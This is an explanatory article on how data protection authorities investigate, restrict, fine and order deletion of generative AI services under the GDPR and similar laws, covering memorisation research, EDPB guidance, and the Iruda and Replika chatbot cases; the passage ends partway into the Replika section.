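# Data protection enforcement against generative AI services

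## What data protection authorities can do to an AI service

Public authorities can use privacy law to investigate, restrict and fine the companies that run chatbots, image generators and similar services. Generative AI systems learn patterns from very large collections of text, images or sound and produce new material of the same kind. Those collections generally contain information about living people, and so do users' conversations with the finished product. In the European Union and many other countries, an independent public body called the data protection authority enforces the law on such information. Italy's Garante, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the authorities in South Korea, Canada and Brazil all took up cases against AI services before any regulator devoted to AI was ready to.

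Data protection authorities were the first regulators to act because they already had a law to enforce. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European authorities had been applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, since May 2018. They had investigators, and they could demand documents and order a company to stop processing personal data. The EU's dedicated AI law, the AI Act, did not enter into force until August 2024, and it applies in stages.

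They also had jurisdiction over foreign companies. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the law covers a company with no office in the Union if it offers goods or services to people there, whether or not they pay. A free chatbot run from California therefore came under European privacy law as soon as its operator offered it to people in Italy. Nor does an authority have to wait for a victim to come forward: according to the EDPB's *GDPR enforcement* page, authorities can open a case on their own initiative as well as on a complaint. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, is the body in which the EU's authorities agree common positions and settle disputes.)

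The law defines its basic terms broadly. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including what that person has made public. Processing means doing anything with such data, including collecting, storing or disclosing them. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it is legally responsible for the processing. Because the law covers only personal data, the authorities cannot act against a chatbot for giving dangerous medical advice or writing malicious code unless personal data are involved.

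### Where personal data enter

Developers get much of their training material from web scraping, the automated copying of publicly available pages. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted for public consultation in July 2026, divide the work into four steps. The developer sets the collection criteria, extracts data from the chosen sources, removes duplicates and stray code, then structures and stores what remains. The first step mostly determines how much the developer knows about the resulting data. A crawler that follows every link can start from a short list of addresses and copy a large portion of the internet, and the controller may then have little idea whose data it holds. The EDPB treats the scraper and a developer who reuses the data as, in principle, each responsible for its own processing, so buying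 a ready-made dataset does not relieve the developer of that responsibility.

During training, the model's parameters change as it processes the examples, and some passages or facts may stay in the model in a form that a user can extract. Engineers call this memorisation. The EDPB also points to inference, where a model combines what it has learned about a person with other information to produce new information about them. There is a separate dispute over whether the trained model is itself personal data, and the answer greatly affects which remedies are available.

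Once the service is running, users supply a third stream of personal data. They provide account details and type in messages that may include information about their health, their marriage or a colleague's conduct. If the company wants to keep those conversations to train later models, it must tell users about this further purpose before it starts.

Finally, a chatbot that answers a question about a named person is processing that person's data again. If the answer is wrong, the chatbot may be spreading a falsehood about someone who has never used the service.

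### The duties that recur in the cases

Every act of processing needs a legal basis, one of the six grounds in Article 6. The contract with a registered user is a plausible ground for running a chat with that user, but it cannot cover the millions of other people whose words are in the training data. Consent is impractical because a scraper has no relationship with these people and most probably cannot identify and ask each of them. The EDPB adds that neither posting on an open page nor the absence of a robots.txt file (a site's machine-readable instructions to crawlers) counts as consent to scraping. Private developers have mostly fallen back on legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent when it is necessary for a lawful interest that the person's rights do not override.

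Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from a person, such as prompts, must give notice at the moment of collection. For data from elsewhere, such as scraped text, Article 14 requires notice within a month at the latest. A controller can skip individual notices under Article 14 if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. In the EDPB's examples, a developer with twenty years of forum posts from thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, may rely on a public notice. A developer that takes two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must notify them individually.

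Data minimisation limits processing to what the purpose requires. In the EDPB's reading, developers can still use large datasets, but they must decide before collection which data they don't need. For instance, they can exclude social networks used mainly by minors, filter out strings that look like telephone numbers, and skip sites that block crawlers.

The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Its drafters had in mind records, where a clerk can find the wrong entry and change it, so the principle fits language models awkwardly because they have no such entries. The EDPB nonetheless applies it to both training data and output. Developers should prefer reliable sources and date what they scrape, and a model that produces personal data has to comply as well.

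People also have the right to obtain a copy of their data from the company (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16), have data erased (Article 17) and object to processing based on legitimate interest (Article 21). The company normally has one month to respond. After an objection, it must stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. These rights can be hard to fulfil because, as the EDPB concedes, personal data cannot easily be deleted from a model after training. *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the Board unusually candid for acknowledging this, and for acknowledging that a controller may not know what it has collected. Under Article 11, if a controller can show that it is unable to identify the person in its data, Articles 15 to 20 do not apply until that person supplies enough information to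 make identification possible.

Some duties concern the company's own preparation:

- Data protection by design (Article 25) requires safeguards from the moment a company chooses its means of processing, and settings that by default use only the data each purpose needs.
- Breach notice (Article 33) gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to tell the authority about a leak or other security failure, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
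- An impact assessment (Article 35) is a written analysis of the risks to people, which a company must complete before it begins any processing likely to put their rights at high risk.

Stricter rules apply to children's consent and to special category data. Where a service offered directly to children relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for anyone under 16, though member states may set a lower age, down to 13. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data (health, political opinions, religion, sexual life and similar matters) unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having manifestly made the data public. Anyone who scrapes the open web will collect such data unintentionally. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment on search engines, the EU's Court of Justice applied the prohibition to an operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and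 capabilities". The EDPB would let an AI developer rely on that reasoning if its activity resembles a search engine's in the relevant respects, the collection is incidental, and it filters before, during and after training. How closely training a model resembles indexing a page is open to argument, and the EDPB leaves it to case-by-case analysis.

### The legitimate interest test

Since so much rests on this one ground, its three conditions matter a good deal. A controller has to meet all of them.

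A company relying on legitimate interests must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This is the easiest requirement to meet. The EDPB accepts as possible examples building a conversational agent to assist users, detecting fraud and improving defences against cyberattack.

The processing must then be necessary for that interest. An authority checks whether the processing achieves the purpose and whether an equally effective alternative would intrude less. Alternatives may include narrower collection criteria, synthetic data, or data with the names replaced. A developer that scraped data indiscriminately has to explain why none of these would have been enough.

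The final step is to weigh the company's interest against the rights of the people concerned. The factors are the sensitivity of the data, the scale and manner of collection, the likely consequences, and what people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, users of a content-sharing site can expect scraping if the site is open to all, does not prohibit scraping and warns them that it may happen, but not if the site blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training on their data. If the balance goes against the company, extra safeguards may change the result, such as an opt-out that works before collection or measures against memorisation. Steps that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

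The Board gives two examples. A company that gathers public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the data or prevent malicious reuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A text developer generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and problematic outputs, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. A developer that relies on a general web crawl cannot be that selective about its material, because the crawl also picks up what people have written about others. The draft dates from July 2026, so the authorities that handled the early cases had to apply the three conditions without it.

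### From a request for information to a ban

Article 58 gives every EU authority the same basic set of powers. In practice, an authority starts with its investigative powers, which let it demand information from a company, carry out audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. If it finds or expects a problem, it can use its corrective powers, which the German authorities' joint conference (DSK) set out in its *Kurzpapier Nr. 2 Aufsichtsbefugnisse/Sanktionen* (2026).

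| Corrective power | What it means for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Warning | Planned processing would probably break the law; available before launch |
| Reprimand | A formal finding that past processing broke the law |
| Order to honour a request | The company must, for example, give a person access to their data |
| Order to comply | The company must change its processing, for example by publishing a proper notice |
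| Limitation or ban | The company must restrict or stop processing |
| Rectification or erasure | The company must correct or delete particular data |
| Suspension of transfers | The company must stop sending data to a recipient outside the EU |
| Fine | A penalty, alone or together with any of the above |

A limitation of processing disrupts a running service the most. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so an order to stop processing the data of people in one country in practice takes the service offline there. Such an order can also take effect much sooner than a fine, which usually follows a full investigation.

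Authorities may combine these measures where necessary and proportionate. The DSK notes that they can enforce their orders with coercive measures such as periodic penalty payments, and that companies can challenge binding decisions in court. Member states may give their authorities further powers, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*.

### Fines

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines, each a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is 10 million euros or 2% for breaching organisational duties, including data protection by design, data breach notification and impact assessment. It is 20 million euros or 4% for breaching the basic principles, processing data without a legal basis, violating people's rights, or failing to comply with an authority's order.

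A firm with a turnover of 10 billion euros can be fined up to 400 million euros for training a model without a legal basis, because 4% of its turnover is more than the fixed sum of 20 million. If it had only failed to carry out an impact assessment, the maximum fine would be 200 million. For a start-up with a turnover of 30 million euros, 4% is 1.2 million, so the fixed sum applies and the maximum fine is 20 million, two thirds of a year's revenue.

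The maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, as the DSK explains, citing a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. Authorities use turnover from the last year before the fining decision, regardless of when the infringement took place. An AI company that broke the law while small and grew tenfold during the investigation therefore faces a maximum based on its later size.

Actual fines are mostly far below these limits, because the authority starts from the gravity of the breach and must keep the fine effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The law firm CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counted about 6.11 billion euros in GDPR fines since 2018, averaging 2.28 million euros each. The largest, 1.2 billion euros against Meta in 2023, concerned international data transfers.

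On 21 September 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines that set out five steps for choosing between a fine and a milder measure. The authority first checks that the infringement can lead to a fine, then identifies whether the controller or a processor (a firm that handles data on a controller's behalf) is liable, and then establishes that the breach was intentional or negligent. Fourth, it weighs aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor infringement will generally lead to no fine and perhaps a reprimand, but for anything more serious there is "a strong presumption that a fine should be imposed". Finally, the authority asks whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive in the particular case, and may depart from the standard approach if there is reason to.

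The German authorities had taken a more neutral position six days earlier, when the DSK wrote that infringements do not always require a fine but that fines are not reserved for exceptional cases. The two positions are compatible, but the Board's presumption would make it harder for an authority to close a serious AI case by accepting only promises of improvement. The consultation on the draft ran until 13 November 2026.

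### Which authority may act

The GDPR makes each data protection authority competent on the territory of its own member state. If a company has no establishment in the EU, only this rule determines which authorities can act against it. Any national authority may open a case, several may do so at once, and each decides for its own country. The company must usually appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27, but the representative is only a point of contact and does not count as an establishment.

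If a company has a central administration or another establishment in the EU that decides why and how to process data, the one-stop-shop rule makes the authority of that country the lead authority for the company's cross-border processing and, in the words of Article 56, its "sole interlocutor". The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities, which can raise reasoned objections. If the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB settles the matter with a binding decision. The Irish DPC is the lead authority for most large American technology firms, and nine of the ten largest GDPR fines come from Ireland, by CMS's count. The EDPB's annual report, as summarised in MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* (2026), recorded 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures for 2025, of which 572 led to final decisions.

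A company therefore has some control over who supervises it, since it can change supervisor by opening an office. It is harder to say what happens to an investigation that another authority has already begun. A Rome court later ruled on that question in OpenAI's case.

In exceptional circumstances, when people's rights need urgent protection, Article 66 allows an authority to order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, even if it is not the lead. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, did both against Meta in 2023. Its authority temporarily banned the company's behavioural advertising in Norway, then went to the EDPB, whose decision led to a ban across the European Economic Area. A small authority can therefore speed up action against a company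 that Ireland supervises, but it must show urgency, and the three-month period starts immediately.

### Powers outside the EU

Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has weaker formal powers than any EU authority. Under the federal private-sector law (PIPEDA), the Commissioner can compel evidence but can end an investigation only with findings and recommendations, and must go to the Federal Court for a binding order. The provincial authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, and Quebec's can also impose financial penalties. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission is closer to the European model, with corrective orders and penalties tied to turnover. A 2023 reform raised the maximum penalty from 3% of the turnover connected with the violation to 3% of total turnover. Brazil's authority can impose only modest fines, up to 2% of a company's Brazilian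 revenue and no more than 50 million reais per infringement, but it can suspend processing as a precaution during an investigation. It suspended Meta's processing of data for AI training on 2 July 2024 and lifted the order on 30 August, after the company presented a compliance plan (Forum on Information and Democracy, *Data protection authorities stand up to big tech*, 2024).

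## Whether the rules reach the trained model itself

Every power described so far concerns the processing of personal data. A training dataset full of names and users' conversations with a chatbot are clearly personal data, but regulators have disagreed about whether the trained model contains any. If it does, storing, copying or selling the model is processing. People can ask the company to remove their data from it, and an authority can order the company to alter or delete it. If the model contains no personal data, the authority can still act on the training data and the model's answers, but anyone may keep the model on a server without a legal basis.

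### How training turns text into weights

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, rather than storing documents as a database does. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) gives the example of a short German question, "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?", which a typical program splits into twelve tokens. During training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the developer can discard the text and keep only the weights.

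Most of what the weights capture is general, such as the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" in German. But training can also make a particular sequence very probable. If the training data contain the same email signature hundreds of times, the model's best prediction after the name and job title may be that person's actual address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that found more memorisation in larger models, with longer prompts, and for text that occurs many times in the training data.

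### How much personal data researchers have recovered

Measuring memorisation properly requires access to the training data, so most of the careful work uses small research models. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested the Pythia family, whose training dataset is public. They verified by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from that dataset, gave each model the text that preceded each item in the original document, and checked whether the model reproduced the item exactly. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, did so for 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, for 2.7%. The largest model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses but at most 5% of the phone numbers. The researchers estimate that the dataset contains about 12.6 million email addresses, so even a much lower rate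 would affect many people.

Luo and colleagues think that such tests exaggerate how much models memorise. If a prompt contains someone's full name and employer, a model can often guess the email address without having memorised it. They tested models trained on public web text in 32 languages, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. Nearly all the successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When the researchers counted only prompts with few such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

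But guessing from clues cannot explain everything. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data included the archived emails of the energy company Enron. The researchers sent it 5,000 prompts that named nobody, and the replies contained on average 374 different email addresses that appear in the archive. The archive probably repeats many of these addresses, which would make them easier to memorise than an address that appears once on a web page.

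Much less is known about personal data in large commercial models, because their developers do not publish the training data. The best recent evidence comes from books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without circumventing either model's safeguards. They had to circumvent GPT-4.1's safeguards, and still recovered only 4%. Most of their experiments with other books yielded 10% or less. A famous novel is an extreme case because it is widely copied and quoted online, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would reproduce a private person's address. But they show that safeguards in commercial products do not reliably prevent models from reproducing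 memorised text.

A low average extraction rate can also hide individual cases that matter. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports relatively low average rates across a range of downloadable models, yet researchers have recovered entire books from one of them, Llama 3.1 70B. Similarly, a low average does not help a person whose phone number a model has memorised.

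### The Hamburg thesis

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner, one of Germany's state regulators, argued that language models store no personal data. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

The Commissioner started from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data. The Commissioner argued that each has a targeted link to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. A token such as "Mü" has no such link, and neither does the learned probability that "ller" follows it. If a chatbot writes that Mia Müller has lied (the paper's example), it has composed a new sentence rather than looked one up.

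The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection knew about the extraction research but doubted its legal relevance, partly because a model's output may match its training data by coincidence. Extraction also takes expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, whereas the Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not require disproportionate effort. Deliberately overcoming a model's protections might be a crime under German law.

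The thesis was convenient for companies. Under it, a business could use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully, because only the developer had broken the law. If a chatbot gave false information about someone, that person could demand access, correction or erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The developer still needed a legal basis for training, and operators were supposed to guard against data extraction.

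The argument from tokens is the weakest part of this reasoning. Single letters of the alphabet contain no information about anyone either, but a text made of them can contain information about Mia Müller. The Commissioner anticipated a comparison with encrypted text and replied that no key exists that would restore the whole training dataset from the weights. That is true, but each person has a separate right to protection, and it hardly matters to someone whose address comes out of a model that the rest of the dataset is lost. The authority of another German state, Baden-Württemberg, took a different view in October 2024. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the authority considered that a person may be identifiable from numerically coded data, and that providers must therefore assess whether third parties can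 obtain personal data from a system's output.

The argument from disproportionate effort was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Ahmed and colleagues got long passages out of two commercial products by asking for them. Developers have the training data, so they can check for matches themselves. However, Luo and colleagues' results support the Commissioner's warning that plausible output does not prove memorisation.

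Few German regulators seem to have defended the thesis since. When the federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models, it stated that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Two people present at a court hearing about Meta in May 2025 told the law professor Pesch that the Hamburg Commissioner abandoned the thesis there (*AI hot mess*).

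### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

National authorities had no common position, so in September 2024 the Irish DPC asked the EDPB for one. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted that December, requires authorities to examine each model to determine whether it is anonymous or should be treated as personal data.

A model whose purpose is to provide information about people in its training data, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice, cannot be anonymous. Under the Board's test, any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. The Board also said that encoding the data makes no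 difference in itself, because information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

An authority estimating these likelihoods must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time involved, the available technology and any other information that would help identify someone. A model that only a firm's employees can use may therefore pass with less testing than one open to the public, where an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods.

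A developer can support its claim of anonymity with several kinds of evidence:

- how it chose its sources, and what personal data it filtered out before training
- training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result
- tests of the finished model against known types of attack
- documents that record these measures and their results.

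Output filters count for less because they can stop a chatbot from displaying a memorised phone number but can't stop someone with direct access to the weights from extracting it. Successful tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the developer tried.

The company bears the burden of proof. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documents that effective measures were taken, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty under Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance. This is probably the most important practical difference from the Hamburg thesis, under which the operator of a language model had nothing to prove about the model itself.

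Companies had hoped for more definite guidance. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted sixteen uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected authorities to reach different conclusions. The criticism is fair with regard to predictability, because the Board doesn't specify what extraction rate counts as insignificant or which tests are sufficient, so two authorities could disagree about the same evidence.

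### Legitimate interest and mitigating measures

The opinion was also the Board's first detailed guidance on whether developers can train models on the basis of legitimate interest. It confirmed that they can if they meet the three conditions that the 2026 draft on web scraping later applied.

The EDPB warned companies that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not mean users can reasonably expect it. The Board also wants authorities to assess the risks to people in the training data separately from the risks to the product's users. Someone whose old forum posts helped train a chatbot may get nothing from it, even though its users may benefit.

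A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add mitigating measures. During development, it could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, which loses little of value if the model only needs to learn how people write. It could wait between collecting data and training on them so that people can object, and let anyone opt out without giving reasons. It could also let people report that a model has reproduced their data, then try to remove the data with unlearning techniques, which adjust a trained model to suppress particular information. After release, it can filter personal data out of the model's output.

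None of these measures guarantees a favourable result, but the list gave regulators specific steps to request. It also gave companies a reason to offer opt-outs broader than the Article 21 right to object, which requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation.

### What unlawful training means for later use

Suppose a company called Fernwell trains a language model on millions of consumer forum posts without a legal basis, and the model memorises the name and phone number of a forum member, Anna. Whether anyone may lawfully use the model depends on who runs it and whether it still contains Anna's data. The Board distinguishes three scenarios.

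In the first case, Fernwell runs its own chatbot on the model. The model still contains Anna's data, so running the chatbot involves processing them, and Fernwell needs a legal basis for that too. The earlier violation does not automatically make the chatbot unlawful. But if Fernwell relies on legitimate interest, the authority has to consider the violation when it balances the interests, partly because Anna had no reason to expect her data to be used this way. An order about the training data may also affect the chatbot. If the authority orders Fernwell to delete Anna's data, Fernwell cannot keep processing them in the chatbot.

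In the second scenario, an insurer licenses the model for its customer service. The insurer is now a controller and responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. It should have made an appropriate check of where the training data came from and whether an authority or a court had found a violation. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks of the insurer's use. If a regulator had already published a decision against Fernwell, the insurer could not plausibly say it did not know. It would be in a better position if Fernwell had built in filters that keep Anna's number out of the answers and that the insurer cannot remove. Under the Hamburg thesis, the insurer would not have needed to ask about the training.

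In the third scenario, Fernwell reworks the model before anyone uses it and can demonstrate that no personal data from the forums can be recovered from it. The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model, and the unlawful training does not affect whether Fernwell or the insurer can lawfully use it later. Customers' prompts are still personal data, but the insurer can process them lawfully if it has a legal basis.

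This third outcome allows a company to break the law, remove the evidence and keep a valuable product. The EDPB says authorities can still penalise the original training and examine the anonymisation, which is itself a form of processing. Whether that deters companies enough depends mostly on the size of the fine. National law may add obstacles. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code prohibits anyone from using data that were processed in violation of the rules.

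### Personal data for one company but not for another

The Board's test is based on what anyone might reasonably do with a model. The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* puts more weight on who holds the data.

The case arose from a bank failure and did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wound up the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and passed those comments to the consultancy Deloitte. datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found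 that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte was a recipient. A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside, according to CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

The Court settled three points. First, a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Second, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position at the time of collection, so the SRB could not avoid it by pointing out that Deloitte was unable to identify anyone. Third, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains, coded data that are personal for the organisation with the key are not always personal for a recipient without it. Lawyers call this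 the relative approach to personal data. Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, treats the judgment as upholding it, and a proposed amendment to the GDPR would write a version of it into the law.

The relative approach suggests that the same model could be personal data for its developer but not for a customer. The Swiss law firm VISCHER argued along these lines before the judgment, writing in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and sees the output. Fernwell has the original posts and could check whether a string of digits is Anna's number, but an insurer that can only query the model through a filter may have no realistic way of obtaining the number.

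The judgment probably helps companies less than this suggests. The comments that Deloitte received had codes in place of names, but a memorised passage often includes the name, so any reader can identify the person. A developer that publishes its model's weights also makes them available to everyone, including people with the skill and additional information to extract personal data. The case for applying the judgment is strongest for a business customer with limited access to a model whose developer removed direct identifiers before training. The judgment may even add to developers' duties. Forum posts are full of opinions, which relate to their authors, and a company that collects posts to pass to an AI laboratory cannot leave the laboratory out of its privacy notice merely because the posts will arrive without names.

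### Orders to delete a model

In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB also confirmed that if a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, the authority can order the company to erase the entire dataset, the model, or both. It must first consider whether such an order is proportionate, given the risk to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the order. It may also consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining the model.

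The best-known precedents come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts even though it had promised to delete them. It had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete data collected from children under 13 without parental consent, and destroy any algorithms derived from those data. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, accepted a five-year ban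 on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them.

The FTC acted under consumer protection law and, in the Kurbo case, children's privacy law, and it sought deletion to deprive the companies of what they had gained by breaking the rules. It therefore did not need to decide whether a model contains personal data. All three companies settled, so no court in these cases had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion without their consent.

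South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, went further in January 2025 and ordered the Singapore company Alipay to destroy a model that scored each user. Apple had commissioned the model to predict whether App Store customers would have enough money to pay. Edaily reported that, to help build it, the payment service Kakao Pay had handed over the phone numbers, email addresses and other details of about 40.45 million people between June 2019 and May 2024. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* says the order put the country at the leading edge of privacy enforcement. Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions, including a penalty of about 5.97 billion won, and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reported that the company was considering an appeal. The lawsuit did not concern the order against Alipay,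 so it leaves open how that order would fare in court.

All these models had a narrow purpose, and the authorities could identify the unlawful data behind them. No authority is publicly known to have ordered the deletion of a large generative model.

Proportionality is probably the main obstacle to ordering a company to delete a general language model. A scoring model built from one company's customer records may owe its entire value to unlawful data, whereas any one person's posts contribute almost nothing to a language model. Deleting the language model would destroy an expensive product and disrupt every business that had built on it, even though most of the training data might be lawful. An authority would have to explain why filters, an opt-out or retraining on a corrected dataset were not enough, and a company with that much at stake would go to court. It could also argue there that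 the model contains no personal data, and the authority would need evidence about that particular model to rebut this.

However, a model's cost should not decide whether it must be deleted. If expensive models are safe from deletion, the largest developers have the least to fear from training first and looking for a legal basis later. A fine solves this problem only if it exceeds what the company gains by keeping the model. Retraining on lawful data is a reasonable middle course, and is easier to justify when the company is about to train a replacement anyway. Commercial models go out of use quickly, and OpenAI has already retired several of its early ones, so a slow investigation may end with an order against a model no longer in use.

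Deletion may not work for models with published weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies. An authority can order the developer to stop distributing it and, under Article 19, to tell known recipients about any erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It could then act against individual businesses that use the model in Europe, but it has no practical way to find every copy. To have much effect, an authority has to intervene before release. Deletion is a more realistic threat for small, specialised models that one company controls, such as a voice clone made without the speaker's permission.

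## Two companion chatbots: Iruda in South Korea and Replika in Italy

South Korea's privacy commission, the PIPC, was the first authority to penalise a chatbot developer over personal data. In April 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, the Seoul start-up behind the companion chatbot Iruda, also written Lee Luda. Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Because it answered users with other people's private messages, the PIPC did not have to decide whether a trained model contains personal data. In February 2023 Italy's Garante blocked Replika, an American companion chatbot, eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT.

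### Iruda and the KakaoTalk messages

Scatter Lab already had a large stock of intimate conversations from its two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the emotions in people's chats on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. Science of Love alone had 7.5 million downloads by 2020, according to Verdict. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of these apps, an average of more than 15,000 per person. It did not delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages.

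The company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies. Iruda therefore copied these messages by design, not because its model had memorised them.

Users soon complained that Iruda made vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Some reported replies containing what looked like real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, and the PIPC opened an investigation on 12 January. Asia Business Daily reported that civil-society groups called the next day for strict punishment and clear legal rules, so that ethical conduct would not depend on companies' goodwill.

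On 28 April 2021 the PIPC found eight violations of the country's privacy law, the most important of which concerned consent. The terms that people accepted when they logged into the two apps mentioned "New Service Development", and Scatter Lab treated this as permission. The PIPC decided that nobody could have foreseen from those words that Scatter Lab would use their private messages to build and run a chatbot, so the company had gone beyond the purpose for which it collected them. At most, the clause could have bound the person who used the app, not the others in the conversation.

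Scatter Lab had also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub between October 2019 and January 2021. The files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships. Korean law allows companies to share pseudonymised data unless they contain information that could identify someone. The company was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, since none of its services checked users' ages.

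The total penalty was 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab used. It consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and an administrative fine of 47.8 million, according to a Yonhap report in the AI Incident Database. Before the 2023 reform, only turnover connected with the violation counted toward the surcharge, and a chatbot that had run for less than a month had probably earned little. The decision mattered more as a precedent, because it was the PIPC's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The PIPC's chairman said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed.

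The reported findings all concern data handling. Iruda's insults had caused much of the public anger, but the privacy law did not cover them.

Scatter Lab promised to carry out the PIPC's corrective orders. It relaunched Iruda in October 2022 on its own messaging app, Nutty, with a language model that generated replies instead of selecting them from users' conversations. A group of users also sued over the use of their data, and Hogan Lovells' *South Korea* lists the Seoul Eastern District Court's judgment of 12 June 2025 as under appeal.

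### The order against Replika

Replika, from the San Francisco company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists who tested it found it had no filter for children and gave them wholly unsuitable replies. App store reviewers complained of inappropriate sexual content.

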